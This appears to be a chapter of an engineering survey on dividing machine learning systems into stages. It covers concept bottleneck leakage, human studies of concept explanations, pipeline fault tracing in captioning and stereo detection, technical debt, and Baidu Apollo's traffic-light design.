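Every chest is striped and every score is above 0.5, so concept accuracy is perfect. But the system identifies the bird from the second decimal place of the score, which is an example of leakage. A person who inspects the system sees "striped chest: yes" both times and may conclude that the stripes identified the bird. A score with three decimal places has 500 possible values above 0.5, enough in principle to identify any of 200 species while still meaning "yes".

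Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by training X-ray systems with only one of the ten concepts at a time. For comparison, a second stage given the true value of that concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept, because no single concept determines the grade. The jointly trained systems had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. The one number labelled as a single feature of the knee therefore contained most of the information the system used to predict the grade.

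The independent systems had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, close to those achievable with the true concepts. Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training may be the only one of the three methods that delivers the intended benefits of concept bottleneck models.

The results also help to locate the remaining errors. The second stage had an error of 0.16 when given the true values of all ten concepts, while the independent system, which uses the same second stage, had an error of 0.44. An engineer who wanted to improve that system should therefore work on how it detects concepts in the X-ray.

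### Leakage without joint training

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that a first stage trained only on concepts can still leak information about the answer, even though the answer plays no part in its training.

Their system had to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The team removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no", and no rule based on those values could do better than 50%. They trained the first stage on the concepts alone, then the second stage on the first stage's scores. The system was right 69% of the time.

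A classifier's score depends on how close an image is to the boundary between "yes" and "no". A handwritten 9, for example, probably looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so its score for "is a 4" will be a little higher, even if both scores are close to zero. The scores therefore describe the digit's shape, and the second stage can learn which shapes belong to odd digits.

The X-ray results fit this account. Margeloiu and colleagues described the sequential systems as similar to those that used true concepts, but in nine of their ten single-concept tests the sequential system had lower error. Predicted values can only be more useful than true ones if they contain extra information.

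In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used meaningless concepts. They divided the space of possible images at random, labeled one side of each division "true", and trained a system to tell odd digits from even ones using these labels.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

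A staged system can thus be quite accurate even when its concepts are nonsense, so its accuracy is not evidence that the concepts are relevant. The middle column shows that rounding scores to "yes" or "no" only partly fixes this. A hundred arbitrary yes-or-no facts about an image still describe it fairly well.

Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In a third experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent quantities were positive. The team gave a jointly trained system concept labels for only two of them. Those two agree half the time, which settles the answer. Otherwise the third decides, so the true values of the two labeled concepts allow at most 75% accuracy. The system exceeded 90%, and each of its two concept scores carried information about the third quantity.

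The team also added a spare, unlabelled number to the interface, hoping it would represent the missing concept. It did not do so reliably, and the labelled scores still carried information beyond what their labels described.

In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) also trace leakage partly to incomplete lists of concepts and partly to first stages that are not expressive enough. They note that training the second stage on predicted probabilities improves its answers but corrupts the concept predictions and makes corrections less effective. So a team that judges its system only by the final answer will tend to choose the version with more leakage.

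### Measuring leakage and reducing it

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines leakage as the information that the predicted concepts ĉ give about the answer y to someone who already knows the true concepts c:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. In the experiment with 4s and 5s, the true concepts are always "no", so they leave one full bit of uncertainty about whether the digit is odd or even. If a system that uses the predicted scores is right 69% of the time, the scores must reduce that uncertainty by at least 0.11 bits, all of which is leakage.

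By this definition, a first stage that passes on only "yes" or "no" and gets every concept right has zero leakage, because its output adds nothing to the true values. If it leaks, it must make some errors on the concepts, which ordinary testing can find. A first stage that passes on scores, as in the example of the two species, can leak while every concept looks correct. Rounded values also make the second stage easier to check, because six yes-or-no concepts have only 64 combinations and a person can review the answer to every one.

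*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on artificial data whose concepts carried no information about the answer. A system that passed unrounded scores to the second stage was highly accurate, which could only be due to leakage, and rounding reduced its accuracy to about 50%. However, rounding also gives the second stage the same input for a confident "yes" as for a doubtful one. The paper's remedy is to run the first stage several times with random parts of the network switched off, round each result, and average them. This kept some information about uncertainty without restoring the accuracy that came from leakage.

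Another approach is to change what the first stage learns. An ordinary concept bottleneck model ensures that a person can work out the concept from the number passed on, but allows the number to contain other information too. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also requires the number to be predictable from the concept. If the concept determines the number completely, the number contains no other information.

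A low leakage score doesn't show that a model uses its concepts to predict the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more each predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true value does. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, and a design called CEM, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of one, scored 0.098. A third design, ECBM, scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. A team therefore needs to check both that the intermediate output carries no extra information about the answer and that the final answer depends on that output. These scores come from one training run of each design, so small differences between them may not mean much.

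*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that not all leakage is undesirable. The experiment with the missing concept shows why someone might think so, since leakage raised accuracy from 75% to over 90%. Leakage may be acceptable to a team that only wants a more accurate system with some editable features. But it is a problem for a team that plans to write a contract for the second stage, because a statement about how f behaves when "bone spurs" is "yes" means little if the number for that concept also encodes the shape of the joint.

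### Separate modules for traffic signs

*Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models* (Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues, 2024) took separation further. Its system for recognising German traffic signs uses a separately trained network for each concept, such as "round shape", "red border" or "number 5". Safety engineers have to find a weakness, fix it and test again, often many times. With a single network, each fix requires retraining the whole model and may make something else worse.

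Comparing the lists of concepts for each sign revealed one weakness before any network was trained. Yield signs and most warning signs are white triangles with a red border, and their lists differ only in the warning sign's symbol, such as a bicycle or a snowflake. If the system misses the snowflake, it will read "beware of ice" as "yield".

The team fixed this by splitting "triangle" into "triangle pointing up" and "triangle pointing down", since only the Yield sign points down. The lists now differ in three concepts. If the system misses the snowflake, its output differs from the correct list in one place and from the Yield list in two, so a rule that picks the closest match still gives the right answer. When the team added random errors to the concept values, the split made recognition of the Yield sign substantially more robust and barely affected other signs.

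That closest-match rule was the best way of combining the concepts. It classified 97.66% of test images correctly with scores and 96.01% with yes-or-no values. The scores probably helped because they reflect each network's confidence. The rule isn't trained, so it can't learn to use information hidden in the decimals, as a trained second stage can.

Next, the team improved four weak modules by adding photographs from Belgian, Arabic and African sign collections. Other countries have different sets of signs, but a collection only needed to include the concept a module was learning. Accuracy on the exclamation mark in the "general caution" sign rose from 91.1% to 95.5%. The other three modules also improved on their concepts, but by amounts within the variation between training runs. Accuracy on whole signs rose from 97.66% to 97.83%.

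The gain is small, and the study does not include an end-to-end model for comparison. Traffic signs are also an unusually favourable case, because their designers built them from a fixed set of shapes, colours and symbols. The study does demonstrate well that a person can find and fix a specific hazard by reading the definition of an interface.

Training modules separately also stops them from dividing the work in a way that doesn't match their names. Suppose a system counts the black dogs in a photograph with three modules: "find dogs", "keep the black ones" and "count". If the team trains all three together on the final count alone, "find dogs" may learn to mark only black dogs while "keep the black ones" passes everything through. The count will still be right, but if an engineer later reuses "find dogs" to count all the dogs in a kennel, it will miss the white ones. To detect this, someone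 has to compare each module's output with the true answer to its sub-task, which requires labels for that sub-task on at least a test set.

### Reasoning text and enforced interfaces

The reasoning that a language model writes before its answer also looks like an intermediate output, but the answer may not depend on it, because the model still has the original question. Koh and colleagues describe the same problem in concept models that also receive the raw input. They call this extra route a side channel, and point out that changing a concept in such a model doesn't cleanly show the concept's effect, because the model may work out the same concept again from the input.

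Suppose a shop allows returns within 30 days, and a customer who bought a kettle on 3 March wants to return it on 10 April. A single model might write that 38 days have passed and then refuse the return. A tester can check whether the calculation mattered by changing "38 days" to "8 days" and letting the model continue. If it still refuses, the written calculation did not determine the answer, at least in that case.

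A staged version could use one call to a language model to find the purchase date on the receipt, another to find the time limit in the shop's terms, and ordinary code to compare them. The code receives only the date and the time limit, so its decision can't depend on the tone of the customer's email. If a person corrects the date, the code updates the decision according to the rule.

The staged version can still leak information if the first call may return any text. It could return "3 March, though this customer complains a lot", and a language model in the next stage might respond to the comment about the customer. Requiring a date in a fixed format prevents this. The call could still pick the wrong date because of other input, so the designer should supply only the receipt.

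Like an incomplete list of concepts, these restrictions can leave out relevant information. For example, the 30-day limit may not apply if the kettle was faulty, but only the email mentions the fault, and the code doesn't receive the email. The single model did receive it and might have taken the fault into account.

### Whether people catch more errors

An intermediate output can be faithful and still fail to help the person who reads it. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two experiments with 705 people in total. In one, people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, they decided which of two sparrow species was in a photograph.

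The team trained the two stages independently and used just six concepts, such as "time pressure" for the emails and "striped chest" for the birds. They randomly assigned people to one of four kinds of support. Each person classified ten items. The model was right about eight and wrong about two, and nobody was told which.

| Support | Emails classified correctly | Sparrows classified correctly |
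|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and the concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the model's answer. Showing the concepts as well raised accuracy by only 2 to 4 points, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

The results for items the model got wrong matter more for safety. With the emails, people who saw only the wrong answer were right 55% of the time, and those who also saw the concepts were right 68% of the time. This difference was barely significant, but it is encouraging evidence that concepts help people catch errors. With the sparrows, there was no significant difference on such items, so the evidence from that task is inconclusive.

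People's corrections were much less reliable than the perfect ones that Koh and colleagues simulated. In the email task, people changed 22% of the concept values that disagreed with the dataset's labels, but also 9% of those that agreed. If 20 of every 100 values were wrong, people correcting at these rates would fix about four of them and spoil about seven correct ones. In the sparrow task, the rates were 33% and 5%, so they would fix about seven and spoil four. This may be why changing concepts was associated with higher accuracy for the sparrows (88% on items where people made a change, 79% on the others) but not for the emails. People can reasonably disagree about whether an email creates time pressure, but not about whether a sparrow's chest is striped.

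About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them, the group's accuracy on the sparrows rose to 86%, significantly higher than that of people who saw only the model's answer. The researchers take this as evidence that using the concepts actively matters, but people who choose to interact may simply be more careful. The researchers reply that the same exclusion made no difference in the email task, so carefulness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Randomly assigning some people to review every concept would have made their case stronger.

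These experiments measured whether people classified items correctly, not whether they could predict the model's output. According to Bogani and colleagues, earlier studies found that concepts help people predict a model's output, but most of them didn't measure whether the concepts improved people's decisions.

### An explanation from a single network

A system can also provide a useful intermediate output without having separate stages. One study of diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease caused by diabetes, used a single network that implicitly divides a photograph of the eye into overlapping patches of 33 by 33 pixels. It scores each patch for signs of disease and averages the scores to get its answer. The map of patch scores is faithful in one important sense, because the network calculates its answer from those scores alone.

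The researchers trained the network only on whether each eye had the disease, without marking where. Even so, ophthalmologists who checked 65 photographs found signs of disease in 96% of the regions the network highlighted. Its accuracy was similar to a standard network's on the original test set and most of ten others.

Six ophthalmologists then judged photographs with different kinds of support. The researchers chose the photographs so that the network was right on 75% of them.

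| Support | All images judged correctly | Mild disease judged correctly | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 48.3% | 15.2 seconds |
| The network's answer and confidence | 75.8% | 61.7% | 15.9 seconds |
| The same, with suspicious patches marked | 78.6% | 73.3% | 11.7 seconds |

As with the emails and sparrows, most of the gain in accuracy came from seeing the network's answer. Marking the patches did not significantly increase accuracy beyond that, even for mild disease, but it made the doctors about a quarter faster. On images the network got wrong, neither kind of support had a significant effect on accuracy. There were only 15 such images in each condition, too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Three of the six doctors also co-wrote the study, which may have made them more comfortable with its display than other doctors would be.

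This network suits detecting early retinopathy because the signs are small and local. A 33-pixel patch can contain a tiny bleed, but it can't show how two distant parts of the retina relate. A single network can therefore do without hand-made labels for an intermediate output if its structure fits the task.

### What stays unexplained inside a stage

The second stage of a concept bottleneck model can be simple enough for a person to understand completely. The first stage is usually a deep network, and an output such as "striped chest: yes" doesn't show what in the photograph produced it.

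Margeloiu and colleagues investigated this with saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each pixel affected an output. The map for the concept "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened with both independent and joint training, so preventing leakage does not solve the problem. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that different concepts often had similar maps. Someone who saw only one map might think the network was using the right part of the image, when it was using the same pixels for several unrelated concepts.

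The labels may be part of the cause. In the standard bird data, every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, even if the bird is facing away from the camera. A network can therefore score well on "striped chest" by recognising the species from its head and giving the label for that species. The first stage has then effectively worked out the answer, and the concepts that are supposed to explain the answer are derived from it. Training on labels for each photograph would discourage this, because photographs of the same species would no longer always have the same labels.

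Saliency maps are weak evidence, however, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing methods may be poorly suited to concept models. A more direct test is to change part of the image and measure the effect. Koh and colleagues trained bird models on photographs in which each species always appeared against the same type of background, then swapped the backgrounds. The end-to-end model misclassified 62.7% of the altered images, and the staged systems misclassified 48% to 50%. Many species share each concept, so each concept appears against many backgrounds, which makes the background less useful for predicting concepts than for predicting species. The staged systems still depended somewhat on the background, since their concept error rate was about twice that on ordinary photographs.

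A designer can restrict the input to a stage. One network could find the wing, conventional code could cut it out, and a second network could classify its pattern. The second network then can't use the head or the background to recognise the species. It might still respond to the wrong feature of the wing, and the network that finds the wing still receives the whole photograph.

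## Engineering studies: designing stages, tracing faults and keeping them up

Readable intermediate outputs should help engineers find the stage that caused an error, as in the invented gauge alarm example. The search is easy when each intermediate output is either right or wrong. It is harder in many working systems, where every stage is partly right and some stages work well only because of how the others behave.

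### Three suspects for one bad caption

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, investigated a system that writes captions for photographs. It has three learned stages:

1. A visual detector lists words that seem to fit the photograph, each with a score. It knows 1,000 words.
2. A language model, far simpler than those that now go by the name, uses the words to write 500 likely captions. It doesn't receive the photograph.
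3. A reranker compares the captions with the photograph and picks the best match.

The system captioned a photograph with no blender in it "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had listed "blender" with a score of only 0.57. The language model had built an implausible sentence around the word but ranked that sentence 108th out of 500. The reranker had then picked it despite the low score for "blender". A better version of any of the three stages might have prevented the error, so an engineer can't say which stage caused it.

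Another photograph showed a keyboard and a teddy bear wearing glasses. The system described a teddy bear sitting on top of a computer. There was no computer, so the researchers deleted that word from the detector's list and gave the correct words, including "wearing" and "glasses", the highest possible score. The new caption was worse, describing a person in glasses holding a teddy bear. The language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses, so it added a person to wear them. Earlier, when "glasses" had a low score, the system had left them out.

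### Simulating a repair before building it

To find out which stage was most worth improving, Nushi and colleagues paid online workers to correct each stage's output. The researchers then ran the remaining stages on the corrected output and asked workers to rate the new captions. For the detector, workers added and removed words. For the language model, they removed captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense, without seeing the photograph. For the reranker, they chose the best of its top ten captions. The test used 1,000 photographs.

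| Stage corrected by hand | Satisfactory captions | Cost of the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | $450 |
| Language model | 59.3% | $900 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | $250 |
| All three | 86.9% | $1,600 |

The system's designers had wrongly assumed that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker. The language model was the most expensive stage to correct and gave the smallest gain, because most captions with faulty language had other faults too. The whole exercise, including $250 for ratings, cost $1,850, which is much less than a team would spend on rebuilding the wrong stage.

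The experiment also showed that one stage can limit the benefit of improving another. Correcting the objects in the detector's list raised the share of satisfactory captions to 69.1%, but correcting the activities left it almost unchanged, at 57.1%, because the language model often couldn't turn a correct activity into a sensible sentence. It wrote captions such as "A woman holding an office". The reranker had at least one good caption among its top ten for only 80.8% of photographs. With all three stages corrected, the share of satisfactory captions exceeded 80.8%, so the earlier corrections must have supplied good captions for some photographs that had none in the top ten.

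A stage that performed as well as a group of people would bring these gains. The gains don't measure how hard it would be to build such a stage, and a modest improvement to the detector might be easier than a large one to the reranker. Nushi and colleagues also suggest testing imperfect repairs by applying only some of the workers' corrections.

Few teams would build this captioning system today, because general models now write captions in one pass. But the method works for any system whose intermediate outputs people can read and replace, including a chain of calls to a language model. Look would have needed to replace outputs in the same way to separate perception faults from planning faults in his driving tests. An end-to-end model has no comparable place to insert a correction.

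### Improvements that survive retraining and still do harm

In the gauge alarm, repairing the dial-finding stage made the alarm worse because the angle stage had learned to compensate for the dial-finding stage's errors. Retraining the angle stage would solve that problem. But in *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied what they call self-defeating improvements, in which an earlier stage gets better on its own test but a later stage gets worse, even after it is retrained on the new output.

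They explain how this can happen by dividing the later stage's error, beyond what the best possible system would make, into three parts:

- Upstream error is the part that would remain even if the later stage used the earlier stage's output in the best possible way.
- Approximation error arises when the later stage is a type of model that can't represent the best way of using that output. A linear model, for example, can't use a curved boundary.
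- Estimation error arises when a suitable rule exists within that type of model, but training doesn't find it, perhaps because there are too few examples.

Improving the earlier stage can increase any of these. Its output may be closer to the truth on average but worse on the cases that matter for the next stage, or harder for the next stage to learn from.

Wu and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a system that detects cars and pedestrians with two cameras side by side. The first stage estimates disparity, how far each point shifts between the left and right images. Conventional code converts disparity into distance and builds a three-dimensional set of points. Two separate learned stages then detect cars and pedestrians.

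Nearby objects shift more than distant ones between the two images from a stereo camera, and this shift is called disparity. Suppose the distance in metres is 400 divided by the disparity in pixels. For an object 10 metres away, with a disparity of 40 pixels, a one-pixel error changes the estimated distance by about 0.3 metres. For an object 40 metres away, with a disparity of 10 pixels, the same error can change it by 4.4 metres. A test that measures error in pixels gives both mistakes the same score.

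The team first trained the disparity stage to minimise errors in distance, then trained a new version to minimise errors in disparity. The new version's average disparity error was lower, 1.21 compared with 1.28. Its error fell from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 metres but rose from about 1.1 to 1.2 beyond that. Most of the cars were fairly far away, and car detection got worse. On a scale from 0 to 100, one type of detector's score fell from 39.9 to 38.8 and another's from 33.6 to 32.8, even though the team had retrained both. With the true disparities, the same detectors scored 68.1 and 55.5. More accurate disparity can therefore improve detection a great deal if the accuracy improves at the distances where the cars are.

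The pedestrian result had a different cause. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparity stage was better, yet the score of one type of pedestrian detector fell from 34.4 to 27.6. It had trained on pedestrians at every distance, and the distant ones had become noisier, which probably made the shape of a pedestrian harder to learn. When the team trained it only on nearby pedestrians, switching to the new disparity stage raised its score from 30.5 to 34.2, still no better than the original 34.4. The new disparity stage and the nearby-only training together raised the other type of detector's score from 43.0 to 46.1.

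A team could reduce the risk by testing each stage with a measure that reflects what the next stage requires. For the car detector, that would be the distance error at the ranges where cars usually appear. But a stage may serve several others with conflicting requirements, as the disparity stage does here. Joint training could balance those requirements, but Wu and colleagues list practical obstacles. A cloud provider may own one of the models, the training data may sit in different data centres, and some models may need retraining every few hours while others are too expensive to retrain that often.

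Changes that are harmless alone can also do harm together. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a system for detecting faked medical images that revises itself in rounds. In one round, it accepted seven changes at once, each of which had passed as safe individually. Afterwards, it recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, reversing its earlier balance between the two kinds of error. It did not recover in the next ten rounds.

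### What conventional modules have and learned ones lack

Software engineers have divided programs into modules for decades, and repairing one module usually improves the program. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, attribute this to specifications. Their example is a tax program with one module that calculates income, one that calculates deductions and one that writes the return. Tax law determines the correct output of each module for any input. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the deductions module is not at fault. Repairing the income module might expose another bug that the first one had hidden, but a programmer can find that bug by checking each module against the rules.

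Developers often use machine learning because they can't write down such rules. People disagree about what makes a good caption, and even where the right answer is clear, a team expects its model to be wrong sometimes. One wrong word from the detector therefore doesn't show that it has failed its requirements. The requirements for the language model also don't state how much error in the word list it must tolerate, so an engineer can't tell which of the two stages should change.

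*Run-Time Prevention of Software Integration Failures of Machine Learning APIs*, by Wan, Liu and colleagues, reports the same weakness in ordinary applications that use learned components from other companies. Even if the component and the application are each well designed, the combination misbehaves when the component's output doesn't suit the code that receives it.

Kästner and colleagues don't think this makes division futile, because conventional modules often have incomplete specifications too. In their example, one plugin for the blogging software WordPress replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and another replaces ":]" with a smiling face. Each works correctly alone, but if the smiley plugin runs first, it destroys the end of the weather tag. Engineers divide such systems anyway, because nobody can understand a large system at once, and most of the time the imperfect division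 works.

It works because engineers expect interactions and prepare for them. Kästner and colleagues recommend three practices that carry over to learned stages:

- Test the stages together. Each stage can come with a set of easy cases that the whole system must always get right, such as clearly visible traffic lights, whatever other stages it contains.
- Isolate the stages, so that they affect each other only through a few agreed messages.
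- Decide in advance how to resolve conflicts. If cruise control, emergency braking and the map each request a different speed, the car takes the lowest.

The lowest-speed rule guarantees that the car never aims to go faster than the lowest speed requested, and it does not require specifying how each component chooses its request. But it also lets one faulty component stop the car on a motorway, so whether the rule is safe depends on where the car is.

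These practices are a stronger reason to build an imperfectly divided system than to rely on one. Joint tests find only the interactions that someone thought to test. A system of 28 models has up to 378 pairs to consider, and a harmful interaction may involve three or more models. Kästner and colleagues acknowledge that unanticipated interactions can have severe consequences.

They also point out that a learning algorithm can fit millions of parameters at once, so it doesn't share people's difficulty with complexity. They think the main reasons to divide a learned system are to build in knowledge of the problem and to reuse models. Another reason is that the people who have to explain the system, or decide whether it is safe, can still handle only limited complexity.

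### What the stages cost

The first cost is labeling the intermediate outputs. The captioning experiment suggests how large this cost can be. Correcting the detector's word lists cost 45 cents per photograph, and at that rate, correcting them for all 160,000 photographs in the dataset would have cost $72,000. The system's designers avoided this expense because each photograph already came with five captions, which contained the words the detector had to learn. The retinal scans came with no comparable data, so ophthalmologists had to mark the tissue in them. Labels for intermediate outputs are cheapest where existing data, a simulator or a sensor supplies them.

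The code between the stages also costs money to maintain. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google estimated that a mature system might be at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which moves data into and out of general-purpose packages. The figure is an illustration from experience. A single end-to-end model also needs code to feed it, but every extra interface adds conversions, checks and settings to maintain.

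In *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models* (2020), Peng, Yang and colleagues examined version 5.0 of Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. They counted 28 learned models in 621,324 lines of code, though Kästner and colleagues give the number of models as 18. The models detect obstacles, lanes and traffic lights, and predict how vehicles and pedestrians will move. Much of the code around them handles their mistakes. For example, it discards traffic lights whose outlines have a negative area, drops outlines that overlap others by 60% or more, and ignores detections whose confidence is below a set threshold.

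Such code can become wrong when a model changes. A threshold of 0.5 may suit one version of a detector but reject too many objects from the next, even if the new version is more accurate. Peng and colleagues warn that the code and the models have to evolve together. They also found that Apollo's automatic tests ran 21.5% of the lines of code and 13.3% of the branches, the alternative paths that a program can take at each decision. The developers had put extra effort into testing perception, because so much else depends on it, but coverage there was still low. The study doesn't compare Apollo with an end-to-end car, so it shows how much work a staged system can require but not how much a single model would save.

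Preprocessing introduces new faults. In the gauge reader from ETH Zurich, the step that straightened images sometimes turned an image that was already straight the wrong way. Apollo uses a detailed map to remove buildings and other background from its laser measurements before a network looks for obstacles. If the map is out of date, this step could remove an obstacle before the network can detect it. Peng and colleagues describe the map as a possible single point of failure because several other parts of Apollo depend on it.

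Stages in series also take time, and a car keeps moving while they run. Three calls to a language model that take two seconds each delay an answer by six seconds if each call needs the previous result. Calls that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so the delay depends on which stages need each other's results as well as on the number of stages.

### Maintenance after an upstream change

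Sculley and colleagues borrowed the term "technical debt" for work that a team postpones to build faster, and that grows when left for maintenance. Their slogan for learned systems is "Changing Anything Changes Everything". It applies within a single model as well as between stages, because changing one input can alter how the model uses all the others.

A chain of stages adds its own forms of technical debt. Suppose a team has a model for one problem and needs to solve a slightly different one. The team can save time by training a small second model to correct the first one's output. If it does this repeatedly, the corrections stack up until improving any single model makes the whole system worse. Sculley and colleagues call this an improvement deadlock. They recommend training the original model to handle the different cases, or building a separate model for the new problem.

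Readable intermediate outputs can also have unexpected users. If one stage publishes a list of detected pedestrians, another team may start using it without telling the stage's owners. An update that works for the original system can then break the other team's product. Controlling access to the output prevents this but makes the output less convenient to reuse.

The amount of retraining depends on how a team schedules its updates. Suppose five stages form a chain, and each changes once a quarter at a different time. A change to the first stage requires retraining the four later stages, a change to the second requires retraining three, and so on, which makes 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 extra retrainings a quarter. If the team releases all five changes together, it can train each stage once, in order, with no extra retraining. But urgent repairs then have to wait or force an unscheduled round of updates.

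A team can instead keep the old version of a stage running until the later stages are ready for the new one. Sculley and colleagues call this a common remedy but warn that old versions go stale and that the team has to maintain several at once. A contract that states a tolerance can also reduce retraining. If tests show that the new output stays within the tolerance, the later stage may not need retraining, though the team still has to test the whole system.

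Pipelines of language models have a newer form of the problem. Developers often define each stage by a prompt, a written instruction to a model that another company runs. *PromptDebt* (2025) notes that developers have to readjust working prompts whenever the provider updates the model. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) describes prompts with no owner and no tests, containing phrases such as "do not apologize" whose purpose nobody remembers. It cites research by Aljohani and Do, who searched more than 93,000 files for comments in which developers admitted to leaving a problem for later. Among the problems specific to language models, the largest category involved prompts.

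These comments record only the problems developers noticed, and they don't measure hours or money. They also don't show that dividing a task makes the debt worse. One long prompt can contain as many forgotten instructions as twelve short ones, and a short prompt with a narrow task is easier to test. But if all twelve stages use the same model, one update from the provider can change them all at once, and the team then loses much of the benefit of changing one stage at a time.

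### Dividing the test and leaving the model whole

Engineers can get some of the help with fault tracing without any of these drawbacks. *DecompoVision* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2023) divides the analysis of a vision model's reliability into parts, but the model itself can remain a single black box.

An object detector reports where each object is and what it is. Hu, Marsso and colleagues treat these as two sub-tasks, localisation and classification, and show that precision, the fraction of reported objects that are correct, divides in the same way:

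precision of detection = precision of localisation × precision of classification, given correct localisation

Suppose a detector reports 100 objects. Eighty of its boxes are in the right place, and 60 of those have the right label. Its precision is 0.6, the product of 0.8 for placing boxes and 0.75 for labeling the well-placed ones. An engineer who sees only the 0.6 can't tell whether to work on the boxes or the labels.

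The team applied this to a reliability requirement that a detector's performance should not fall when rain, fog or some other disturbance alters the image. They compared two detectors on photographs of people, both with an average precision of 0.39. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first detector met the requirement to a degree of 0.77 for localisation and 0.84 for classification, while the second scored 0.81 and 0.73. A designer who only needs to know that something is in the way might choose the second detector for its better localisation, while one who needs to distinguish people from other objects might prefer the first.

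If both sub-tasks meet their requirements, the whole task does too. But the whole task can meet its requirement even when one sub-task doesn't, because a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. If fog reduced localisation from 0.8 to 0.75 and somehow raised classification from 0.75 to 0.8, overall precision would still be 0.6, but testing the sub-tasks separately would reveal the loss.

Dividing the test also lets a team reuse experimental results. A team that has already measured how well people locate and classify objects doesn't have to repeat those experiments when it tests a model that also traces each object's outline. Hu, Marsso and colleagues estimate that such reuse can reduce the time for the human experiments by a third.

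The method works only when both the outputs and the measure of success can be split into matching parts. It can show which kind of error a model makes, but not how the error arises, because a single network doesn't have to locate an object before classifying it. It also gives engineers nothing to replace or correct between the sub-tasks. A team that mainly needs to know where a model is weak should probably try the method before dividing the model.

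### Choosing where to divide

The studies of captions, concepts and driving suggest four conditions for a good interface. The quantity that passes through it should be nameable, measurable, sufficient for the next stage and affordable to label. A team can check all four before it trains anything:

1. Write a definition of the quantity, including its units and what the stage should output when the quantity is missing or unclear. Ask two people to apply the definition independently to the same 50 real inputs. If they often disagree, as people might about whether an email creates "time pressure", the definition needs work.
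2. Find a way to get the true value that doesn't depend on the model, such as an instrument, a simulator or a careful annotator. Without one, nobody can tell whether the stage is wrong.
3. Give the correct values, and nothing else, to a person or simple program standing in for the next stage. Count how often the final answer is right. If it is often wrong, the interface leaves out something the task needs.
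4. Estimate the cost of labels for training, testing and later revisions, and compare it with the cost of labelling only final answers.

The third check, testing the next stage on true concepts, is the easiest to forget. Teams tend to test on predicted values, which makes it hard to tell whether a failure comes from an inadequate interface or from errors in the earlier stage. Testing on true concepts separated these two causes in the knee X-ray experiments. Nushi and colleagues similarly suggest having people stand in for a component that would be difficult or expensive to build. The check needs enough examples, since 100 correct answers in a row show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%.

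Apollo divides traffic-light recognition into good stages. The map indicates whether to expect a light, and one network draws a box around it in the camera image. Another network, chosen by the light's shape, then classifies its colour. The box is easy to name, and a tester can measure how well it overlaps the real light. A person who sees only the contents of the box can usually tell the colour, and drawing boxes takes much less skill than marking tissue in a retinal scan. The division has also lasted into version 9.0 of Apollo, which *Moving Forward* (2024) describes as using one model to find the light and another to recognise its colour.

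Even with this interface, one image can't show whether a light is blinking. Apollo handles this with conventional code that stores recent colours. When recognition fails briefly, the code can fill in the last reliable colour. It also applies rules, for example that a yellow light will not immediately turn green. Developers would have to check that rule carefully in Britain, where red and amber appear together just before green. Because the rule is explicit, they can find and change it without retraining a network.

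The captioning system's word list is a bad way to divide the task, although it meets three of the four conditions. Most of the words are easy to name, people can correct the list, and the existing captions supply the labels. But the list isn't sufficient. A person given only "man", "dog" and "biting" would have to guess who is biting whom. Similarly, the list for the teddy bear doesn't record who is wearing the glasses. A better detector can't solve this, because even a perfect list omits the relationship. The limited vocabulary also loses information. One photograph showed a guitar, but "guitar" was not among the 1,000 words, so no later stage could use it.

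The designers could widen the interface to include relationships, such as "the bear is wearing the glasses". The intermediate output would stay readable, but someone would have to define and label the relationships. Alternatively, they could give the language model the photograph. That would supply the missing information without new labels, but the caption could then depend on details missing from the list, so correcting the list might no longer correct the caption. If neither option is worthwhile, it is better to let one model write the caption and divide only the test.

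## Accident reports and the choices of driving companies

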